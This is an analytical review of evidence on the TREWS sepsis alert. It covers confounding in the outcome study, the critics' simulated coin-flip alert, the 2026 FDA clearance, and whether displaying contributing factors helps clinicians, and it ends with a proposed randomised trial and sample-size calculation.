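Patients with a prompt confirmation also had less organ failure and shorter stays. *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’* (Adams, Henry and Saria, 2022), published a few months later by three of the study's researchers, adjusted for more variables and reported slightly smaller differences. At 72 hours, organ-failure scores had worsened by 0.22 points less in patients with a prompt confirmation. The score runs from 0 to 24, so this average difference is small, though it could hide large differences for a few patients.

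Among patients who survived, the median stay was 9.1 hours shorter. Leaving out patients who died makes this result hard to interpret, because any very sick patients saved by prompt treatment would probably have had long stays, making the alert look less useful by this measure.

### The patients without a prompt confirmation

The comparison group included patients whose alerts nobody answered in time, as well as those whose alerts a provider dismissed or confirmed too late to count. The response-log preprint gives enough counts to estimate the size of each group among all 8,033 flagged patients with the sepsis label, 3,722 of whom had no confirmation within three hours.

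| What happened to the alert | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed within three hours | 1,632 | 44% |
| Confirmed after three hours | 1,077 | 29% |
| Dismissed after three hours | 583 | 16% |
| Never answered | 430 | 12% |

These counts include patients who were already on antibiotics, so the proportions in the outcome study may differ. But dismissals probably made up a large part of its comparison group too.

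The comparison group included patients whose alerts were dismissed, and they are a poor substitute for patients who had no alert. A physician who has recorded that a patient doesn't have sepsis may be slower to reconsider than one who was never asked. If so, some patients in the comparison group did worse than they would have in a hospital without TREWS, and the study's estimate of the system's benefit would be too high. Providers were also more likely to dismiss alerts on severely ill patients, who were more likely to die for other reasons. Adjusting for measured severity may not have fully removed that difference.

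All 6,877 patients were in hospitals that used TREWS, and all of them triggered an alert. The study therefore compares outcomes for patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed with outcomes for those whose alerts were not. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know how outcomes differ with and without the alert.

The design has the advantage of comparing patients from the time of the alert, when their records already contained some evidence of sepsis. Studies of sepsis treatment often measure delay from triage in the emergency department, when a patient may show no sign of sepsis and nobody could reasonably be expected to treat it. Adams and colleagues argue that triage is therefore not a useful starting point. Even at the time of the alert, though, doctors may have differed in how strongly they suspected sepsis.

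### What doctors already suspected

In the outcome study, 75% of patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly had a lactate above 2, compared with 61% of the others. A high lactate usually means a higher risk of death, so on that measure alone the confirmed group should have done worse. But a high lactate also makes sepsis easier to recognise, and a doctor who recognises sepsis will both confirm the alert and start treatment quickly.

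Outside critics Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues argued in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls* (2022) that having an early lactate test mattered more than its result, because the test is a sign that staff have already begun to investigate sepsis. The outcome study adjusted for abnormal lactate but not for whether anyone had ordered the test. Care that was under way before the alert could therefore have been credited to TREWS.

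To demonstrate the problem, the critics simulated an alert that no clinician ever saw and that therefore could not have helped anyone. Using the records of emergency patients from two health systems, they simulated repeated coin flips for each patient from the time of triage, and the "alert" fired at the first head. They then randomly assigned 60% of the patients who already had a lactate result above 1 to the "study" group, the equivalent of a prompt confirmation. Everyone else went into the control group.

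The study group nevertheless did better in both sets of records.

| | UC San Diego: study | UC San Diego: control | Grady Hospital: study | Grady Hospital: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 658 | 2,745 | 1,614 | 5,942 |
| Median hours to antibiotics | 2.2 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Died in hospital | 3.3% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The difference in deaths persisted after adjustment for age, sex, chronic illness, organ failure and lactate level. It disappeared only when the researchers adjusted for whether a lactate result was present. So even after adjustment for many patient characteristics, an analysis can show an apparent survival benefit from an alert that never existed.

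The experiment's weakness is that Nemati and colleagues chose how strongly the lactate test would determine the groups, and made the link extreme. Everyone in their study group had a lactate result above 1 before the alert, but by their own numbers only about one in six of the control group can have had one. Adams and colleagues objected that real providers don't behave like this and would soon ignore an alert that fired at random. Their records from Johns Hopkins support the first point. There, 73.6% of the patients with a prompt confirmation had a lactate test ordered before the alert, compared with 64.6% of the rest, a much smaller gap than in the experiment.

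The critics had still identified a real difference between the groups, and it was larger for blood cultures than for lactate.

| Ordered in the 24 hours before the alert | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed within three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate test | 73.6% | 64.6% |
| Blood cultures | 70.1% | 51.4% |
| Fluids | 55.6% | 47.7% |

Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect a serious infection, so somebody had probably thought of infection before the TREWS alert in 70% of the patients whom the study counts as successes. The alert could still have helped by prompting a doctor to give antibiotics without waiting any longer for results.

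Adams and colleagues reran their analysis with these orders included, along with the time since each order, the time of day and how busy the unit was. The difference in deaths shrank again but did not disappear.

| Analysis | Difference in deaths, percentage points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 4.6 | 24% |
| Original adjustment | 3.3 | 18.7% or 18.18% |
| Adjustment with earlier orders and workload added | 2.7 (1.1–4.5) | 15.2% (6.3–23.7%) |

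The reanalysis is good evidence against the claim that the published result was "likely to be severely biased", because the new variables removed only about a sixth of the adjusted difference. But an order is a crude measure of what a doctor thinks. One physician may order cultures as a precaution and another because the patient looks close to collapse, and the adjustment treats both alike if the orders came at the same time. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure suspicion directly.

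As a rough illustration, suppose that patients whose doctors were already alarmed died 10 percentage points less often than otherwise similar patients, because they got faster care. To produce the whole 2.7-point difference, these patients would have to be 27 points more common in the confirmed group, even after accounting for the orders their doctors had placed. That seems a lot, since the groups differed by only 19 points on blood cultures, but an imbalance of 13.5 points would account for half of the difference. Prompt use of the alert may well have helped some patients, but 2.7 points is more likely to overstate the benefit than to understate it.

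Both sides in this dispute have commercial interests. Henry and Saria stand to gain from sales of TREWS, and Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded Healcisio, a start-up from the University of California San Diego. The critique and the reply are both preprints that have not been peer-reviewed.

### Over-treatment and the missing comparison

The antibiotic analysis and the outcome study cover only patients whom the researchers later labelled as having sepsis, so they cannot be used to detect harm to other patients, such as those who received antibiotics because of a false alarm. In the response-log data, 4,276 of the 8,587 prompt confirmations were for patients without the sepsis label.

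Henry and colleagues did not measure how many of those patients received unnecessary antibiotics. Some probably needed antibiotics for infections without sepsis. Hospitals could roughly estimate over-treatment by comparing total antibiotic use, and infections that antibiotics can cause, before and after introducing the alert.

How much over-treatment is acceptable depends on how many lives the alert saves. If prompt confirmation prevents one death in every 37 patients, as the 2.7-point difference implies, many unnecessary courses of antibiotics would be acceptable, but they would be much harder to justify if most of the difference comes from confounding. This uncertainty about deaths makes the lack of data on over-treatment more serious.

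False alarms could also harm patients who do have sepsis because, as Nemati and colleagues point out, they may distract staff and delay the evaluation of other patients. The slow treatment would then be attributed to the clinicians instead of the software. Nemati and colleagues also note that sepsis patients whom TREWS never flagged had a lower unadjusted death rate than those whose alerts were promptly confirmed. The patients TREWS missed may have been less ill, so this difference is no reason to think the alert is harmful, but it does show how much the result depends on which patients the researchers compare.

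A fairer test would switch off the alert for randomly chosen patients. Critical Care Reviews describes a trial of a different sepsis alert in which the software also ran on the control wards but didn't show alerts to doctors. The researchers could then compare patients who would have triggered an alert with similar patients whose doctors saw one. They calculated that they needed 65,250 patients to detect a fall in hospital deaths of less than one percentage point. Such a trial needs so many patients partly because it has to count everyone on the wards, including the many whom an alert can't help.

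TREWS also ran silently at each of the five hospitals before launch, so the team could in principle have compared patients flagged before and after launch. Other changes in care could have biased that comparison too, but it would not have depended on which alerts doctors chose to confirm. Neither the response-log preprint nor the reply to the critics reports such a comparison. According to Nemati and colleagues, the researchers who ran the outcome study agree that large randomised trials are needed to confirm their findings.

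### The 2026 clearance

The FDA cleared the commercial version of TREWS as a medical device without such a trial. Bayesian Health applied in March 2025 and received clearance in April 2026, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). The FDA found the device equivalent to an existing product, Sepsis ImmunoScore, which calculates one risk score for a patient after a clinician has suspected sepsis and ordered a blood culture. The Bayesian Health device monitors adult patients continuously, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. According to the FDA documents, clinicians should not use its flag as the sole basis for a diagnosis.

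The clinical evidence in the FDA application came from a validation study that measured detection, not survival. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026), a summary of the FDA file, describes a retrospective test on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals, in which physicians helped decide which patients had sepsis. The device flagged 79.4% of the encounters with sepsis and correctly left 89.5% of the others unflagged. Medical Device Network credited the clearance to the separate Nature Medicine results, including the 18% reduction in deaths.

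Innolitics lists the target for both measures as a confidence interval entirely above 80%. The interval for detection was 74.2% to 84.6%, so by that standard the device missed its detection target, but the FDA still cleared it. The summary doesn't explain this, and the target may have applied to a different way of counting.

In the validation study, 11.7% of flags were correct, compared with 25% precision at Johns Hopkins. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the validation study counted individual flags and one patient could presumably trigger several. The published rates imply that about 19% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. Doctors using the commercial version can still expect most flags to be false alarms.

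Bayesian Health (2026) described the clearance as the first for continuous AI monitoring of sepsis. According to CIDRAP, the company also claims that no other cleared AI device detects sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The device may sometimes detect sepsis that early, but in the outcome study, clinicians had ordered blood cultures for 63% of all patients before TREWS alerted.

Some coverage of the clearance also presented the association with survival as a proven effect. 24x7's *FDA Approves AI Early Warning System Hospital Sepsis Detection*, citing a Johns Hopkins release, reported that the system "has reduced hospital deaths by nearly 20%". The figure most likely comes from the outcome study, which compared sepsis patients by how their doctors responded to an alert. The study did not measure whether fewer people died in the five hospitals after TREWS was introduced.

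## Whether the factor display itself made a difference

The idea that the contributing-factor display increased the use of TREWS comes mostly from the system's developers, Henry and colleagues, who suggested in their response-log preprint that avoiding a "black box" may have improved adoption. In the same passage, they offered other possible reasons: TREWS was more accurate than comparable systems, raised fewer alerts and ran inside the record software.

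*What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, Smith's news article for the American Medical Association, quotes Kathleen Blake, one of the association's senior advisers, as saying the researchers "postulate that it was because they told users what factors triggered the algorithm". Her retelling makes the claim firmer, because one of several possible reasons now sounds like the main one.

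### Why the rollout cannot settle the question

Clinicians got the display along with a fairly accurate model, few alerts, warnings they could check at the bedside, training, and a page that fitted into their work. Any of these could explain why they used TREWS.

Outside researchers Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues propose similar reasons in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023). They suggest that clinicians may have accepted TREWS and Duke University's Sepsis Watch because developers could validate both systems against known diagnoses, both helped staff coordinate and prioritise care, and anyone who distrusted the alerts could easily ignore them. They do not include explanations of individual alerts among their reasons. Their account is informed speculation and is no better tested than the developers' account.

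Clinicians used TREWS, as all these accounts predict, so their use of it isn't evidence for one account over another. Suppose clinicians had answered 40% of the old pop-ups (an invented figure, since the records were unavailable) and then answered 89% of TREWS alerts. The 49-point rise could be 45 points from accuracy, 4 from training and none from the display, or it could be 20 from the display and 29 from everything else.

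The staggered rollout can't show whether the display made a difference, because each hospital received the whole package. The regression can't either, because it only compares things that varied between alerts, such as the patient's age or the time of day. Even a record of who read the list would be a poor substitute for an experiment. Providers probably look harder at the reasons for an alert when it puzzles them, so those who read the list could make more mistakes than those who didn't, even if the list helped them.

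The display's effect may also depend on how accurate the alerts are. A list of reasons is worth reading if the alerts are right fairly often, but few doctors would study it if nearly every alert were false. The display might therefore have helped at Johns Hopkins but made no difference in a hospital with a worse model. Henry and colleagues say their own results depend on this system's performance, interface and place in clinical work.

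### What users of other alerts said

Sepsis Watch is a useful comparison because it showed clinicians no reasons for its predictions. To predict whether an emergency patient will develop sepsis within four hours, it uses deep learning, a type of machine learning whose calculations are especially hard to follow. Nurses on the hospital's rapid response team monitor the risk scores remotely. When a patient is at high risk or already meets the criteria for sepsis, a nurse reads the chart and phones the emergency physician.

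Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed seven of the physicians and eight of the nurses. Neither group felt able to judge the model's validity from how it worked. Their trust depended on how accurate and useful it had seemed in practice, much as at the first TREWS hospital. The nurses, who had seen data on the program's success, were much more positive than the physicians, who complained of missed cases, false positives and disruptive calls.

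Even without a list of contributing factors, the physicians had theories about how the model worked. One would "bet you money" that ordering blood cultures would bring a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later, and concluded that the model gave the cultures too much weight. A list could have confirmed or corrected this suspicion, but the physician had to infer how the model worked from the phone calls.

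Physicians did get some clinical explanation with a Sepsis Watch alert, but it came from the nurse who called them rather than from the model. One nurse described opening each call with details from the chart to show the physician that she had reviewed the patient.

Clinicians at two hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system put more weight on understanding the system. Schwartz, George and colleagues, in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 17 users of CONCERN, which predicts whether a patient will deteriorate for any reason. Users can click its coloured risk marker to see five categories of evidence and how much each contributed. Clinicians wanted to know how the model worked in general and why a particular patient got the score they did. They also cared about accuracy, which they judged mainly by whether the score matched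 their own impression of the patient.

| | TREWS | Sepsis Watch | CONCERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewees | 13 physicians, 7 nurses | 7 physicians, 8 nurses | 8 physicians, 1 physician assistant, 8 nurses |
| Predicts | Sepsis | Sepsis | Deterioration from any cause |
| Reasons given | Starred measurements | None from the model, but a nurse reviews the chart and phones | Five categories of evidence, with their relative importance |
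| Users' experience | At least six months | Interviews began four months after launch | One to six months |

The type of evidence each system used could explain much of the difference. CONCERN relies heavily on nurses' documentation patterns, including how often they write notes and record vital signs, because these change when nurses are worried. A physician can't see these patterns at the bedside. One physician found a patient marked as higher risk when staff had been documenting a lot for unrelated reasons. TREWS relied more on measurements that a physician would check anyway, and at the first hospital it didn't alert until the patient had a detectable problem.

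Clinicians may therefore need reasons most when they can't check a warning against the patient. The three interview studies are consistent with this idea but barely test it, because the systems also differed in training, accuracy and who received the alert. CONCERN was introduced during the COVID-19 pandemic, which limited in-person teaching, so its users may have wanted the display to tell them what TREWS users had learned in training.

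The questions also differed. Schwartz and colleagues started from a theory that trust depends on understanding and accuracy, and they asked about both. Few people, when asked, will say that understanding a medical tool doesn't matter. Even so, some CONCERN users said they didn't need much detail because the score was only one of the things they considered, which is close to what the TREWS physicians said.

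In *Health Care Professionals’ Experience of Using AI*, Ayorinde, Mensah and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of AI tools in routine use, including the TREWS interviews. In many of the studies, staff worried about not understanding the output or the rationale behind it, and doubts about accuracy also recurred. But clinicians can want an explanation, and feel better for having one, without making better decisions.

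### Experiments on sepsis treatment

An experiment can separate these effects by giving clinicians the same advice with and without reasons. The sepsis experiments described here concern how much fluid or blood-pressure medication to give, not whether the patient has sepsis, but they are still closer to TREWS than most laboratory studies of AI advice.

In the 2023 study by Sivaraman and colleagues, 24 intensive care clinicians each made decisions about four patients while thinking aloud. They handled the first patient without AI and the second with a written recommendation. For the third, they also saw a chart of the five measurements that had contributed most to how the AI classified the patient. For the fourth, they saw a ranking of alternative treatments instead of the chart.

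Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it showed the chart of measurements with its written recommendation than when it showed the recommendation alone. They also rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But they chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time in all three AI conditions. They would have matched it 33% of the time without seeing any recommendation.

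The conditions always came in the same order, so familiarity with the software could account for some of the better ratings. The steady 42% is also only weak evidence that the chart had no effect. It represents ten of just 24 decisions in each condition, so the study could easily have missed a change of 20 percentage points.

The clinicians' comments suggest that an explanation can make people more or less likely to agree with a recommendation. One clinician rejected a recommendation after failing to see why low urea, a waste product in the blood, would be a reason to start fluids. Another was surprised that the chart gave weight to urea and not to a pressure reading, and spent "a little bit more mental energy" trying to work out why. If a chart persuades some clinicians and dissuades others, the average rate of agreement may hardly change.

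The 2023 dosing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison. Among its 86 doctors, different doctors chose doses for the same patient. Some saw the AI's suggestion alone, and others also saw a list of five important measurements.

| Average change from doses chosen without advice | AI doses alone | AI doses with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid, ml per hour | 90 | 85 |
| Blood-pressure drug, micrograms per kg per minute | 0.05 | 0.05 |

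The advice influenced the doctors, but adding the list made no noticeable difference. Doctors took 83 seconds on a typical case with the list and 79 seconds without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

That result counts against the stars, but not decisively, because the list chose measurements in almost the opposite way. The AI sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended a treatment for each. Its list showed the measurements that were most typical of the patient's group. A TREWS star tended to mark a value that was far from average and had affected the score. Unusual values are easier to connect with a diagnosis, and several doctors in the experiment complained that the listed measurements made little physiological sense.

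The two 2023 experiments had no agreed right answers, so they couldn't show whether explanations improved decisions. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether 38 physicians in a simulated ward would reject invented AI advice when it was dangerously wrong. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. But every recommendation came with four explanations, so the study can't show whether physicians would have done worse without them.

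Nagendran and colleagues used eye-tracking data from 19 of those physicians to compare how long they looked at each explanation with how long they would have by chance, given its size. The physicians looked at the list of important measurements for 3.3 times as long as chance would predict, the lowest ratio of the four explanations. The highest was 6.1, for examples of similar past patients, which the physicians rated as the least useful.

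The largest and newest of these experiments did measure the quality of decisions. For *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), including Suchi Saria of the TREWS team, recruited 228 critical care physicians in the United States. Each physician chose treatments for four to six complicated cases, and five sepsis experts had rated every option beforehand. The physicians saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid, and they received no advice on one case.

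| Type of advice | Best-rated treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No type of advice clearly beat having none, since the nine-point gain from a single recommendation could be due to chance. The difference between giving a single recommendation and giving options to avoid was less likely to be due to chance. Physicians given a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it every time, often by choosing a treatment close to the recommended one.

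This experiment varied the form of the advice but not the reasons for it, so it doesn't directly test the stars. Its results cast doubt on the assumption that more information helps. Sivaraman and colleagues suspect that the simplest format did best because it left physicians free to think about the patient. A display of contributing factors could have the same problem as the more complex formats if interpreting it takes attention away from the patient.

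*Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 study of how critical care clinicians use different kinds of AI information, found, however, that flagging unusual features helped some of them update their first assessment once they were open to other options. Flagging seemed unlikely to change decisions that guidelines already dictated. That could limit the value of stars in emergency departments, where sepsis care follows a protocol, but the study relied on observation and interviews and calls for a quantitative test.

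Experiments outside sepsis have had mixed results. Nagendran and colleagues cite one in which doctors who weren't specialists in reading chest X-rays became more accurate when the AI explained its advice, and another, on antidepressant choices, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately bad recommendations. The X-ray study is perhaps the better guide to TREWS, because both involve a diagnosis, but a doctor can check a point on an image far more quickly than the meaning of a starred heart rate.

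### How to test the stars

A direct test would randomly assign TREWS users to one of two versions of the alert page. Both would use the same model, threshold, icon, treatment section, and list of measurements and values, but only one would have stars. A third version without the list would test whether the values themselves help. Removing stars is a much smaller intervention than withholding alerts, so such a trial should be easier to justify to a hospital.

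The researchers would need to count right and wrong answers for patients with and without sepsis. The first row below uses the confirmation rates from the response logs, with sepsis defined by the researchers' label. The other two rows are invented.

| | Confirmed, of 100 alerts with sepsis | Confirmed, of 300 alerts without sepsis | Correct answers, of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rates | 71 | 75 | 296 |
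| Stars make providers readier to confirm | 78 | 105 | 273 |
| Stars improve providers' judgment | 78 | 60 | 318 |

In both invented cases, wrong dismissals fall from 29 to 22, so both would look like successes in a trial that included only patients with sepsis. But in one case, the stars have only made providers more likely to agree with the computer, and thirty more patients without sepsis might get treatment they don't need as a result.

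If the stars prompted more orders, they could also produce more retrospective sepsis labels, so independent physicians should decide which patients had sepsis. They would review a sample of all the alerts without knowing which version of the page the provider saw or how the provider answered.

The trial would also have to record whether clinicians looked at the stars, not just whether they opened the page. Putting the list behind a click would give a clearer record, but the extra step would discourage some clinicians from reading it. Eye-tracking is more precise but less practical. In the simulated ward, the glasses gave usable data for only half of the 38 physicians, and cameras on a real ward would also record patients.

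The main comparison should be between everyone assigned stars and everyone assigned none, regardless of who looked at the list. Comparing only those who looked would bring back the problem that some providers read the list because a case was difficult. The viewing data would help explain a null result. If providers rarely looked, a more noticeable display might still work, but if they looked often and made no better decisions, the stars themselves would more likely be the problem.

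A study should measure time separately, both from opening the page to answering and from the alert to treatment. A provider who notices an abnormal value because of a star may reach the same decision sooner, which would be a benefit even if accuracy stayed the same.

The number of alerts needed depends on how small a benefit matters. A standard formula gives the number for each version:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

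p₁ is the share of sepsis alerts that providers wrongly dismiss without stars, and p₂ is the share with stars. The 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The trial would need about 1,220 answered alerts on sepsis patients for each version to detect a fall from 29% to 24%, and about 3,470 to detect a fall from 29% to 26%.

Detecting the smaller effect would therefore take about 6,940 alerts in total. The five hospitals recorded 7,603 answered alerts on sepsis-labelled patients during the response-log study. At their average monthly rate, they would together need about 14 months to reach 6,940.

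These figures assume that every answer is independent, which matters when choosing whether to randomise clinicians or whole units. Staff on the same unit share habits, so their answers tend to be alike. If the correlation between answers within a unit were only 0.01, a trial of 50 units could never supply more information than 5,000 independent answers (50 divided by 0.01), however long it ran, and 5,000 is too few to detect the smaller effect.

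Randomising individual clinicians largely avoids this limit, since nearly 2,000 providers answered alerts in the earlier study. But colleagues share patients and talk to each other, so a physician without stars might hear about them from a nurse who has them. That would make the two versions look more alike than they are. As a compromise, each unit could switch between versions in a random order, so that researchers can compare the unit with itself.

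A quicker first step would be to show doctors past TREWS alerts on a computer, with and without stars. The 2026 treatment experiment collected its responses in seven weeks, and the typical physician finished in 18 minutes. The cases could include false alarms caused by a mistyped creatinine or a pulse taken while the patient was in pain, to see whether stars help doctors catch them. But people in an experiment know they are supposed to read the screen, so only a trial on working wards could show whether busy doctors would look at the stars.
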